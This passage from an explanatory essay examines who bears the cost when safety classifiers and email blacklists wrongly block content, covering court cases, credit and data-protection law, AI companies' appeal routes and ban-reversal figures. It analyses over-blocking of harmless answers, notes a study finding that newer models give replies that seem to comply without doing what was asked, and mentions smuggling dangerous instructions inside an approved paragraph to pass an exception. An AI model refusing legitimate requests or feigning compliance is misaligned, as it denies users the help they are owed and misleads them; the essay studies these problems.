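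Amazon says it does not monitor SORBS or UCEPROTECT because they have no measurable effect on delivery to the major providers. It also says it cannot get its addresses off either list because of how the operators list and delist addresses. The statement is out of date for SORBS, which closed in 2024. Amazon's claim that the lists have no measurable effect also conflicts with Osali, who believed in 2016 that Yahoo, AOL and Microsoft were using UCEPROTECT. Amazon and Contabo both have a reason to play down a listing they can't remove, but their accounts agree, and Amazon can see what happens to its own mail.

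Adobe's *Top Blocklists*, a guide for companies that send marketing email, says that no major North American internet provider uses SpamCop to decide what to block, but that it can significantly affect mail between businesses.

Large providers still rely on Spamhaus, even though its SBL is harder to get off than SpamCop. Accuracy probably matters more than fair removal rules in keeping an operator's most important subscribers. In the 2008 measurements, SORBS had a far higher false positive rate than Spamhaus, and a large mail provider would notice that difference long before it noticed how an operator treats removal requests. Subscribers want a list that stops spam without losing their users' mail. They have little reason to care whether a wrongly listed sender waits a day or a month for removal, as long as there are few such senders.

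Amazon suggests that senders who can't get off a list ask the administrator of the mail server that rejected their message for an exception. The request should include the error codes, the message headers, an estimate of how much mail the listing affects, and the reasons the sender thinks the block is wrong. Senders have to repeat the request for every other list subscriber that blocks their mail. If asking for an exception fails, they can pay for an IP address that no one else uses.

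Many email providers also keep internal blacklists that they rarely share with outsiders. Amazon warns that being on one can have a major impact on delivery to that provider's users. Senders can't look up these listings, and the public operators' removal procedures don't apply to them.

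## Contracts, court cases and statutes: who pays for a wrong block

Senders who can't get off a blacklist can sue, but most of them probably accept the loss. That loss rarely affects the blacklist's operators and subscribers, which partly explains how they treat complaints.

### How the costs fall

| Party | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of missed abuse | Chance of noticing a wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|
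| Operator | Handling complaints | Subscribers may leave | Low, unless someone complains |
| Deployer or mail administrator | Support requests, sometimes a lost customer | Angry users, bad publicity, possibly lawsuits | Low, unless someone complains |
| Blocked user or sender | A lost answer, account or sale | Usually none | High for many email senders, lower for users of AI products |
| Intended recipient | A message or answer that never arrives | Spam, or harm from the content | Very low for email |

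A user who asks a chatbot a question is usually both the person blocked and the intended recipient. With email, the blocked sender and the recipient are different people, and the recipient often doesn't know that anyone tried to write.

Subscribers give a blacklist operator its income or, if the list is free, its influence. They see the spam that gets through, but not the legitimate invoice that the list blocked. The person who sent the invoice is usually not the operator's customer, so has no subscription to cancel.

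A small calculation shows how this affects the choice of threshold. Suppose a classifier's score p is an accurate probability that a text is harmful. Showing a harmful text costs the deployer M, and blocking a harmless one costs it B. The deployer loses least, on average, if it blocks whenever p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means whenever

p > B / (B + M)

Suppose that showing a harmful text causes a total loss of 90 and a wrong block causes a total loss of 10. Total losses are then lowest if the deployer blocks texts whose probability of harm is above 10 / 100, or 0.10. If the deployer bears the whole loss from a harmful text but only a tenth of the loss from a wrong block, its own losses are lowest at a threshold of 1 / 91, or about 0.011. It will therefore block every text with a probability of harm between 1.1% and 10%, although on average those blocks cause more loss than they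 prevent.

The problem arises when a deployer bears a different share of each cost. A deployer that bore a tenth of both would still choose a threshold of 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. A deployer that nobody blamed for harmful texts would block too little. Deployers of well-known chatbots probably lean towards blocking too much, because a harmful answer can make the news and a wrongly blocked paragraph about paracetamol won't.

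### What suppliers promise their customers

The contracts leave nearly all of these losses with the deployer. OpenAI released its gpt-oss-safeguard models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies software "as is" and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. It excludes liability for damages unless the law requires it or the supplier agrees to it in writing. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which also covers the guard model Llama Guard 3, contains similar disclaimers but adds a requirement that deployers indemnify Meta against claims by others arising from their use of the model. If a study app wrongly blocked a user and the user sued Meta, Meta could require the app's developer to cover its costs.

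OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 did not guarantee that its services would be accurate or free of errors. The terms capped most claims at the amount the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Since the moderation service is free, a deployer that used only that service would have had a cap of zero.

Terms like these are normal for software, and they cover missed abuse as well as wrong blocks, so they don't by themselves encourage over-blocking. But they remove one way the supplier could be made to pay for a wrong block. A deployer that loses a hospital contract because of the supplier's classifier can't recover much from the supplier, and the blocked user has no contract with the supplier.

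### A blacklist as an opinion

Lewis and Sergeant argue for the same division of responsibility in RFC 6471, the guidelines for blacklist operators. They say that an operator who publishes a list is expressing an opinion, and that the list blocks nothing without subscribers. Subscribers use it voluntarily, so they must deal with the consequences. In Lewis and Sergeant's view, operators may choose any listing criteria they describe clearly, even criteria that cause some "collateral damage", a term the two consider emotionally loaded.

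This is reasonable if subscribers know what they are getting. Lewis and Sergeant give administrators eleven sets of questions to ask before adopting a list, including whether anyone has published comparative evaluations, and advise them to consider a trial period. A deployer would struggle to answer some of those questions about a hosted AI classifier with no published false positive rate.

Lewis and Sergeant don't suggest that a subscriber responsible for a block owes the sender compensation. They also mention that some operators forbid subscribers to name a list if they use it contrary to its instructions. That spares the operator complaints about blocks it can't undo, but a sender whose mail bounces because of the misuse may not learn which list was involved.

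### The suits against MAPS

Several companies challenged the idea that the operator isn't responsible by suing MAPS, the operator of the Realtime Blackhole List.

| Company | First ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yesmail, an email marketer | July 2000: judge temporarily barred MAPS from listing it | Both sides agreed to lift the order |
| Harris Interactive, a polling company | August 2000: judge refused a temporary order | Harris dropped the suit in September 2000; MAPS delisted it in August 2001 |
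| Exactis, an email marketer | November 2000: judge temporarily barred MAPS from listing it | Settlement in October 2001 |
| Media3, a web host | January 2001: judge refused an injunction | Settlement and delisting in August 2001 |

All four rulings were preliminary, and the parties settled or gave up before any court decided whether a blacklist operator is liable to a sender it lists. Companies could still get quick relief. Yesmail obtained an order before MAPS had listed it (Computerworld, *Judge blocks Yesmail.com blacklisting*, 2000). MAPS wanted Yesmail to make people confirm by email that they had signed up. The two sides then began negotiating a joint statement on consent, according to Chief Marketer's *Cease Fire*.

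Exactis went to court after MAPS blacklisted about 150 of its mail servers, according to InternetNews' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS*. The listing "effectively shut down" the company for two days, Computerworld's *E-mail marketer settles suit against MAPS* reported. The court order forced MAPS to take the servers off its list. Spam Resource (2001) doubted the company's statement that neither it nor its clients sent spam, because each client had its own way of getting permission from recipients.

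Harris also sued the list's subscribers, including AOL, Microsoft's Hotmail and Qwest. The judge refused an order against MAPS, and a MAPS spokesperson said Harris had overstated the harm to its own business (Schonwald, 2000, *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case*). But AOL stopped using the list, and Microsoft let the polls through while still denying any liability, as Out-Law reported. Harris's vice president said the company could then reach 98.3% of the 6.6 million people on its panel (Naraine, 2000, *Jabs Traded, Slugfest Ends*), and Harris dropped the case.

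This bears out Lewis and Sergeant's point that subscribers decide what gets blocked. According to Chief Marketer's *Split Decision*, some providers restored Harris's mail even though it was still on the list. But Harris still could not reach about 112,000 people on its panel, and it waited almost another year for the list itself to be corrected. That correction came through the agreement described in InternetNews' *MAPS, Harris Interactive Put Aside Differences* (2001). A small company could hardly have sued a dozen internet providers at once.

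The Media3 case tested whether a listing can be defamatory. MAPS called the company "spam-friendly" because it hosted websites that sold software for sending bulk email. The judge doubted that this was defamatory, since the statement "appears to be accurate" (McCullagh, 2001, *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List*). But MAPS had listed a whole block of 256 addresses, which Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware* criticized. A ruling on whether the label was accurate for Media3 did not help its other customers in that block.

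SpamCop also won at an early stage. The email marketer OptInRealBig sued it in 2004 over the spam reports SpamCop sends to internet providers. According to ClickZ's *OptInRealBig Denied Injunction in Case Against SpamCop*, the judge refused an injunction because the marketer hadn't shown that SpamCop acted with malice or that sending the reports was legally wrongful.

### e360 v. Spamhaus: from $11.7 million to $3

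One sender, the marketing company e360 Insight, did win a final judgment against a blacklist operator. It sued Spamhaus, which is based in Britain, for defamation and for interfering with its existing and prospective business. Spamhaus first responded, then told the court it would no longer defend itself. The court entered a default judgment, so e360 won without having to prove its case.

The damages were based on a sworn statement by e360's owner, David Linhardt, who claimed $9,250,000 for lost work with prospective customers and $2,465,000 for other losses. The 2010 trial ruling, *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, records that the court awarded the full $11,715,000 without challenge. Spamhaus then changed its mind and appealed. According to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), the appeals court upheld the default judgment but threw out the damages and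 the injunction because Linhardt's statement alone wasn't enough evidence.

e360 now only had to give a reasonable estimate of its losses, but it failed to do so, according to the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). Linhardt repeatedly missed his deposition, and e360 named sixteen new witnesses very late. Its estimate rose to $135 million, fell to $122 million before the trial and ended at $30 million in closing arguments. The trial judge found Linhardt's figures unreliable.

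The trial judge accepted only that e360 had lost three customers, who together paid about $27,000 a month and would probably have stayed for one more month. He awarded $27,000 for that loss and one dollar for each of the other two claims. On the second appeal, the judges pointed out that $27,000 was revenue, not profit. Linhardt had admitted that e360 owed royalties whenever its emails earned money, but nobody had shown how much. The judges therefore cut the $27,000 to one dollar, reducing the total award to three dollars.

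No court examined whether the listing was justified, so the judgment is poor evidence on that question. It doesn't settle the operator's liability either. *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that Spamhaus had a viable immunity defence that was lost amid the procedural complications.

e360's case against Spamhaus shows how hard it is for a blocked sender to prove its losses. e360 wanted to question Spamhaus staff who might know which providers used the list and how many emails they had blocked. The Seventh Circuit thought the staff were unlikely to know, because Spamhaus blocked no email itself and gave the list away without recording who used it. The supplier of a downloadable guard model would be in much the same position, but the operator of a hosted classifier has customer accounts and may have logs.

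### Immunity for suppliers of filters

The immunity defence comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996, partly to encourage filters that parents could use against pornography. Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects online services and their users when they restrict access, in good faith, to material they consider obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". Paragraph (B) protects those who give others the technical means to restrict such material, and doesn't mention good faith.

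The Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009) applied paragraph (B) to security software. Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed a program that showed them ads. Kaspersky's software treated the program as malicious. Zango claimed customers couldn't override the decision, because users who clicked "Allow" got a second warning and were denied access anyway.

The judges held that Kaspersky was immune even if that was true. Customers had chosen to install the software, and anyone who disliked it could remove it and buy a less restrictive product. The statute's technical definition requires that many users have access to a server, and Kaspersky met it because its customers connected to its update servers.

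Judge Fisher agreed with the result but saw a weakness in relying on the market. If a filter blocks something without the user's knowledge, the user won't think to switch filters or complain to the blocked company. Zango knew about the problem because its users had complained. Fisher worried that suppliers could use the immunity to block competitors, or to block material on a "malicious whim". Zango argued that paragraph (B) implicitly requires good faith, but it raised the argument too late, so the court didn't decide it.

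Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit took up Fisher's warning about competitors in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Enigma and Malwarebytes both sold security software, and for eight years neither had flagged the other's products. In late 2016, Malwarebytes extended its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to programs that users did not seem to like, and immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular products. Malwarebytes said these products used deceptive tactics to scare people into downloading them, while Enigma said the new definition was a pretext for taking its customers.

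The judges held, by two votes to one, that the immunity doesn't cover blocking a rival's product for anticompetitive reasons. They also rejected Enigma's argument that "otherwise objectionable" covers only sexual or violent material, so the immunity remained broad for suppliers without such a motive. Judge Rawlinson dissented because the statute makes no exception for competitors. She thought the majority's real complaint was that Congress had written the statute too broadly.

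The next issue in the suit was whether Malwarebytes had stated facts or opinions. In 2023, the appeals court revived the case a second time. The majority held that "malicious" and "threat" were closer to statements of fact when a security company applied them to a competitor's software (quoted in Enigma Software Group, 2023). The dissent pointed out that Malwarebytes told users it relied on judgment and sometimes made mistakes, and gave an address for requesting reconsideration (described in *The fact/opinion divide*, Tushnet's blog, 2023). So an appeals channel may also help an operator argue that its labels are opinions.

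In June 2024, a judge again refused to dismiss Enigma's main claims, according to *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?* (2024), a post on Tushnet's blog. More than seven years after Enigma sued, the parties were still arguing about whether the case could go ahead, and few people whose text is wrongly blocked could afford to litigate for that long.

Neither ruling involved an AI model's output, but a hosted safety classifier seems to fit *Zango* well because it filters content and many deployers reach it through a server. *Zango* less clearly covers a downloaded guard model that never contacts its supplier. The exception in *Enigma* could matter if an operator that also sells AI models used its classifier, for commercial reasons, to block text recommending a competitor. The exception wouldn't help the nursing student, because nobody had a motive to block her answer.

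US law may also add to the imbalance in the threshold calculation. Section 230(c)(1) protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided, so it may not protect a deployer whose own model writes a harmful answer. Section 230(c)(2) probably does protect a deployer that withholds a harmless answer. This would give the deployer's lawyers good reason to prefer the lower threshold, which blocks more answers.

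### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as agent

A recent employment case takes a different approach to outside scorers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that Workday had acted as their agent under federal anti-discrimination laws (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

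The court rejected the plaintiff's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing indicated that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, since its customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The court did so partly to avoid a loophole in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

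On 16 May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed Mobley's age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, so that he could notify other applicants aged 40 and over, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. The court also ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, according to SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, whereas e360 never got comparable information from Spamhaus.

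In June 2026, the court also let claims against Workday under California law go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). FMG Law notes that one claim is that the software may use employment gaps as a stand-in for disability. The employers' association ASE thinks the ruling could make a California vendor liable for hiring decisions across the country, and thinks an appeals court might overturn it. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

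The agent theory would apply to a safety classifier only if the deployer had delegated the decision and the block breached a legal duty the deployer owed the blocked person. Delegation seems plausible when software blocks everything the classifier flags. Employers have a legal duty not to reject people because of race, age or disability, but a chatbot company is generally free to withhold an answer about paracetamol. Users would have a better argument if they could show that a classifier blocked their dialect or discussion of their disability, provided a discrimination law covered the service at all.

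If courts hold vendors liable, SGR Law expects disputes about indemnities. A licence like Meta's could then shift the cost back to the deployer.

### Disputes under US credit reporting law

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 puts duties directly on the outside party. It covers agencies that collect information about people and sell reports to lenders, employers and others. A wrong entry can follow a person from one lender to the next, much like a shared classifier's error. The dispute procedure works as follows:

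- A lender that refuses someone because of a report must tell the person, name the agency and explain the right to see the report and dispute it.
- The person can then dispute an entry with the agency for free. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during that time.
- Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the agency must notify whoever supplied the information.
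- It must correct or delete anything that it finds inaccurate or can't verify.
- If the person asks, it must tell recent recipients of the report about a deletion.

Because an agency must delete any entry it can't verify, the burden of proof falls on the agency. e360 lost its award because it had difficulty proving its losses, but under the credit law, people can claim between $100 and $1,000 for wilful violations without showing how much money they lost.

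People who sue in federal court must still have suffered a real injury. TransUnion, a credit agency, flagged people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers if their first and last names matched a listed person's. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court let 1,853 people sue over the contents of their files because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. Another 6,332 had the same kind of false alert, but they couldn't sue over it in federal court because TransUnion hadn't sent their reports to anyone during the period the case covered.

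The act mostly doesn't cover classifiers that judge texts. A report has to be about a person, for example their character or reputation, and someone has to use it, or expect to use it, to decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions. The agency also has to charge for its reports or run as a non-profit cooperative. A score for an answer about paracetamol doesn't describe a person and isn't used to decide whether someone qualifies for any of these. An operator that combined flags into a reputation score for each user, and sold it to companies deciding whom to accept as customers, would come much closer to being covered.

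In Kistler v. Eightfold AI, a January 2026 suit that SGR Law lists among the important cases, job applicants want to extend the act to AI profiles of candidates. If they succeed, vendors that score applicants for employers would have to show the applicants their results and handle their disputes. The act still wouldn't cover vendors that score text.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

European data protection law can also treat an outside scorer as the decision-maker. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a woman a poor credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

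Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

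The court wanted to close a gap like the one in Mobley's case. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. In a second case, C-203/22, the court held in February 2025 that people are entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how such a system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

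For the SCHUFA ruling to apply to a safety classifier, the following would have to be true:

- The classifier processes personal data and the result concerns an identifiable person. A therapy transcript linked to an account may qualify, but a paragraph from a textbook wouldn't.
- The effect on that person is legal or similarly significant. A withheld answer would rarely be enough, though losing an account needed for work might be.
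- The deployer relies heavily on the score. Software that blocks whatever the operator flags seems to meet this condition. A system that treats the flag as one of many signals, as SpamAssassin does with blacklists, probably doesn't.

OpenAI advises against using its scores as automatic blocking decisions, but that advice may not protect the company, since the court in the SCHUFA case looked at what the recipient does with the score. SCHUFA had also insisted that its customers made their own decisions. An operator usually doesn't know whether a deployer closes accounts automatically or sends flagged ones to a reviewer, so it may not know whether its scores count as decisions.

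## Appeals against AI safety classifiers, and how a classifier can be corrected

Hardly anyone will sue over a withheld answer, so a person who is wrongly blocked mostly depends on whatever appeals process the product's company offers. Most of the AI products whose policies researchers have read either have no appeals process or have one meant for people who have lost an account.

### What 14 AI tools offered in 2024

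In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the moderation policies of 14 popular American AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected the policies between September and December 2024 and found them spread across 44 web pages.

Only five of the 14 tools clearly described an appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts. Three tools invited feedback from users who thought a block was mistaken. The image generator DreamStudio blurred pictures that might be inappropriate, and its help page advised unhappy users to try a different prompt. Yet 12 of the 14 made users ultimately responsible for what the tool produced.

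The policies also said little about who did the checking. Adobe's guidelines for its image generator Firefly mentioned "available technologies, vendors, or processes", so a blocked user couldn't tell from them whether an outside classifier was involved.

Gao and colleagues then studied Reddit discussions about six of the tools. According to a summary by the University of Chicago, users generally found that the tools blocked obviously malicious requests, but fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories. Explanations were generic, and appeals could be very slow. Identical requests sometimes got different results, which annoyed people but meant that a blocked user could try the same request again and might succeed. The discussions show what kinds of complaint exist but not how common they are, since people whose requests go through have little reason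 to post about it.

Social platforms have a similar gap. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that platforms generally apply their ordinary appeals process to AI-generated posts, but only Reddit and X described appeals when discussing how they moderate such posts.

### Losing an answer and losing an account

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that the company typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked response, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances. Its appeals process covers bans much better than the more common responses. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains how to appeal and gives examples of enforcement actions, such as account restrictions, warnings and limits on sharing a conversation, but doesn't include blocked responses among them.

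The table combines OpenAI's help page on warnings and suspensions with Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

| What the user has lost or received | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | No separate appeal; contact support | No route described |
| A warning | Link in the warning email, or a form | Email to the company |
| An account, temporarily | Link in the suspension email | Form, after logging in |
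| An account, permanently | Link in the closure email, or a form | Form, after logging in |
| An organisation's access | No separate route described | A "Request a review" button |

Neither company promises to answer by a specific date, and Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than usual. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users of a decision and the reasons for it. If an appeal succeeds, the company reverses the enforcement action, but it doesn't say whether anyone also reviews the classifier.

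Deployers can receive warnings too. Anthropic links its warnings to the amount of violating behaviour across a customer's whole API account, so a nursing app could get a warning because a classifier wrongly flagged questions from many different students.

A post on OpenAI's forum, *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, describes what happened when a user challenged a single block. The user had asked for an artistic image of a woman wrapped in transparent plastic. The error message gave fairly good notice. It included the category (sexual content), a request number and an instruction to contact OpenAI if the block was a mistake.

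But the writer found no contact form, and OpenAI's support chatbot said there was no way to appeal a block through the API and that customers on some plans might not be able to contact support at all. Other forum members suggested asking the chatbot for a human or emailing a bug report about "over-refusal".

This is one person's experience, and the chatbot may have been wrong about the company's rules. However, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the same kind of chat interface as the official contact point for EU users, who can also phone.

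Some users never find out that there is anything to appeal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly give replies that seem to comply but don't do what the user asked. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the AI model refused to answer or a separate classifier blocked the answer. This matters because correcting the classifier won't help if the model itself refused.

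### Exemptions, and who should fix the error

Deployers often have more options than their users. They can raise an adjustable threshold or switch to another classifier, and Microsoft lets approved customers turn its filter off. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list exceptions to the company's usage policy and a "Cyber Verification Program", presumably for security professionals whose work looks like hacking. Such exemptions help a hospital that can prove what it does, but they do little for a student who uses a general chatbot, and they don't correct the classifier's mistake for everyone else.

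Wisniak points out that a platform with its own model can fix an error by changing the model or its training data. When the model comes from outside, it is unclear whether the platform or the supplier should act. The United Nations' principles on business and human rights partly answer this. A company that causes harm must stop it, and one that contributes to harm must stop contributing and use its influence to reduce what remains. By that reasoning, the deployer should release the wrongly blocked answer and press the operator to correct the classifier, since only the operator can change a hosted one.

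Wisniak thinks language models could help sort appeals and explain decisions but shouldn't decide appeals, because one automated judgement would then simply confirm another. The risk is greatest when both models make the same mistakes, as the two guards in the PGuard test sometimes did. A reasonable compromise might be to let a different model grant appeals in low-risk categories, but allow only a person to refuse them.

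### How often appeals against bans succeed

The table combines the figures on account bans that Anthropic published for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), the second half of 2025 (Anthropic) and the first half of 2026 (Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The percentages are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
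|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In 2026, the number of accounts Anthropic banned rose almost eightfold, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more generous. The figures also include bans for reasons unrelated to content, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't measure classifier errors.

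The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of the bans, but most banned people never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. The true number is probably much lower, since people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal. None of these figures covers blocked answers.

### When the EU's Digital Services Act applies

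The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people in the EU some rights against companies that moderate their content. Article 17's duty to state reasons applies to hosting services, which store information "provided by, and at the request of" a user (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*). The duties to handle complaints (Article 20) and take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) apply only to online platforms, and Article 19 exempts small companies from both.

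These rules apply in the usual way when a social network removes a user's AI-written story because a shared classifier flagged it. They fit a chatbot's answer badly, because the model wrote it in response to the user's question. Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, has examined how a law that distinguishes hosting content from creating it should treat such systems. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, whether AI output counts as third-party content is open to dispute, but treating the providers like hosts might be pragmatic. Ershad (2026) would rather create a new legal category for them. Whether a user can demand reasons for a withheld answer is therefore unsettled.

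On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI extra duties to meet by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function. Anthropic says it is well below the threshold.

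The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce broad risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it doesn't give users a right to appeal against a withheld answer. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but argues that OpenAI may have to assess it as a system related to search. The paper also notes that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI. Researchers might use that data to study over-blocking of health information, for instance, which would help people who never file an appeal.

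OpenAI and Anthropic treat their chatbots as partly covered by the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ordinary ChatGPT interface among the services it reports on. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't say whether a blocked answer is one of them. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's report for 2024 covered account terminations and the moderation of particular features, such as shared conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the act. So EU users probably have a better claim when they lose an account or the ability to share a conversation than when an answer is blocked.

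### What outside dispute settlement has achieved

People with a claim against a platform can take it to a certified dispute body at little or no charge, according to *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform must engage in good faith, and the user can still go to court.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in 2025 the Berlin body User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. That figure may overstate how often platforms were wrong, because they often didn't send the disputed content. In cases about restricted content that User Rights expected the platform to supply, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. A second body, ACE, sided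 with users in 59% of the about 3,000 cases where it could see the content.

Winning an appeal often changed nothing. TikTok followed User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only around 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software. They all have an interest in the system's success, but they report its failures openly.

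Platforms' own complaint systems also reverse many decisions. *DSA appeals do they work*, an analysis of official reports, found that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. People choose which decisions to dispute, so neither rate shows how often moderation decisions are wrong overall.

Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use the rulings to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems, which would help other users of the same platform. But the platform is the party to the dispute, so if it used a third-party classifier, the classifier's operator may never hear about the ruling.

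### Why a classifier has no entry to delete

A blacklist operator can remove one IP address without changing any other entry. A classifier scores the nursing student's answer using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It uses the same weights to score other texts, so it has no separate entry for that answer that someone could delete.

A toy classifier shows the difficulty. It looks for certain features in a text, adds up a weight for each one it finds, and uses the logistic function to convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the student's answer has three features: it mentions a dose, it mentions an overdose, and it uses clinical terms. A message urging someone to take an overdose has the first two. If retraining lowers the weights of the answer's three features by δ each, the sum for any other text falls as well:

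fall in the sum = δ × (number of features the text shares with the answer)

Lowering the answer's score from 0.62 to 0.40 requires a δ of about 0.3. The sum for the harmful message then falls by about 0.6. If the message scored 0.60 before, it now scores 0.45, and a deployer with a threshold of 0.5 will show it.

Developers can prevent this by training on harmful messages at the same time, so that the model learns to rely on what separates the two texts. A real model has far more weights and subtler features, but a change made for one text still affects others, and nobody can list all the affected texts beforehand.

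### Six possible corrections

Several corrections avoid retraining. The delays in the table are rough estimates for a hosted classifier.

| Correction | Texts it helps | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for an exact text | Only that text | Minutes after approval | The text is harmful in another setting |
| Exception for similar texts | Paraphrases of an approved text | Hours or days, with testing | Harmful texts that resemble it get through |
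| Higher threshold | All texts scoring between the old threshold and the new one | Minutes | Harmful texts in that range get through |
| Edited written policy | Texts that the changed rule covers | Hours or days, with testing | The model reads the new rule too broadly |
| Retraining | Texts of the same kind, if it works | Weeks | New mistakes elsewhere |
| Return to an earlier version | Texts that the latest update broke | Minutes | Loss of later improvements |

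The operator can store a hash of an exact text and check new text against it before running the classifier, as Meta's "ignore" banks do for images. This suits a textbook page or an uploaded transcript. It is nearly useless for the student's answer, because the AI model will probably word it differently next time.

An exception for similar texts reaches further. The operator can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how close it is to an approved text. If x₀ is the approved text and s(x) the classifier's score for a new text x, the rule could be:

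allow x if similarity(x, x₀) > c and s(x) < u

The first limit, c, controls how broadly the exception applies. The second, u, keeps the exception from releasing texts that the classifier rates as extremely harmful. Without it, someone could get dangerous instructions released by placing them inside an approved paragraph. But if u is 0.9, the exception can't release a harmless text that scores 0.97, and errors like that are the ones that block a text at every deployer. An operator would have to set u by testing harmful texts that closely resemble the approved one.

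Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 is the easiest correction for a deployer to make on its own, but also the least precise. It would release the student's answer along with every other output scored between those two values, harmful or not.

A guard model that reads a written policy can be corrected more precisely. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a prompt that asks a model, after judging a post, to briefly explain its decision and quote the policy passages behind it, even if it allowed the post. If the model cites the same sentence for twenty wrongly blocked clinical answers, the policy's author has a good idea which sentence to rewrite.

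But the model gives these quotations after its decision, and Wisniak warns that a language model's explanation may misrepresent how the model decided. The author can check whether the suspect sentence affected the decision by deleting it and running the twenty answers again.

In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark that tests moderation under changing rules, one prompt instructs the model to treat a text as acceptable unless it clearly breaks a listed rule. A policy with that instruction should cause fewer wrong blocks than one that has no rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic describes its classifiers as "prompted or specially fine-tuned" versions of Claude. Presumably, the company can correct the prompted ones by rewriting the prompt, while the fine-tuned ones may need new training.

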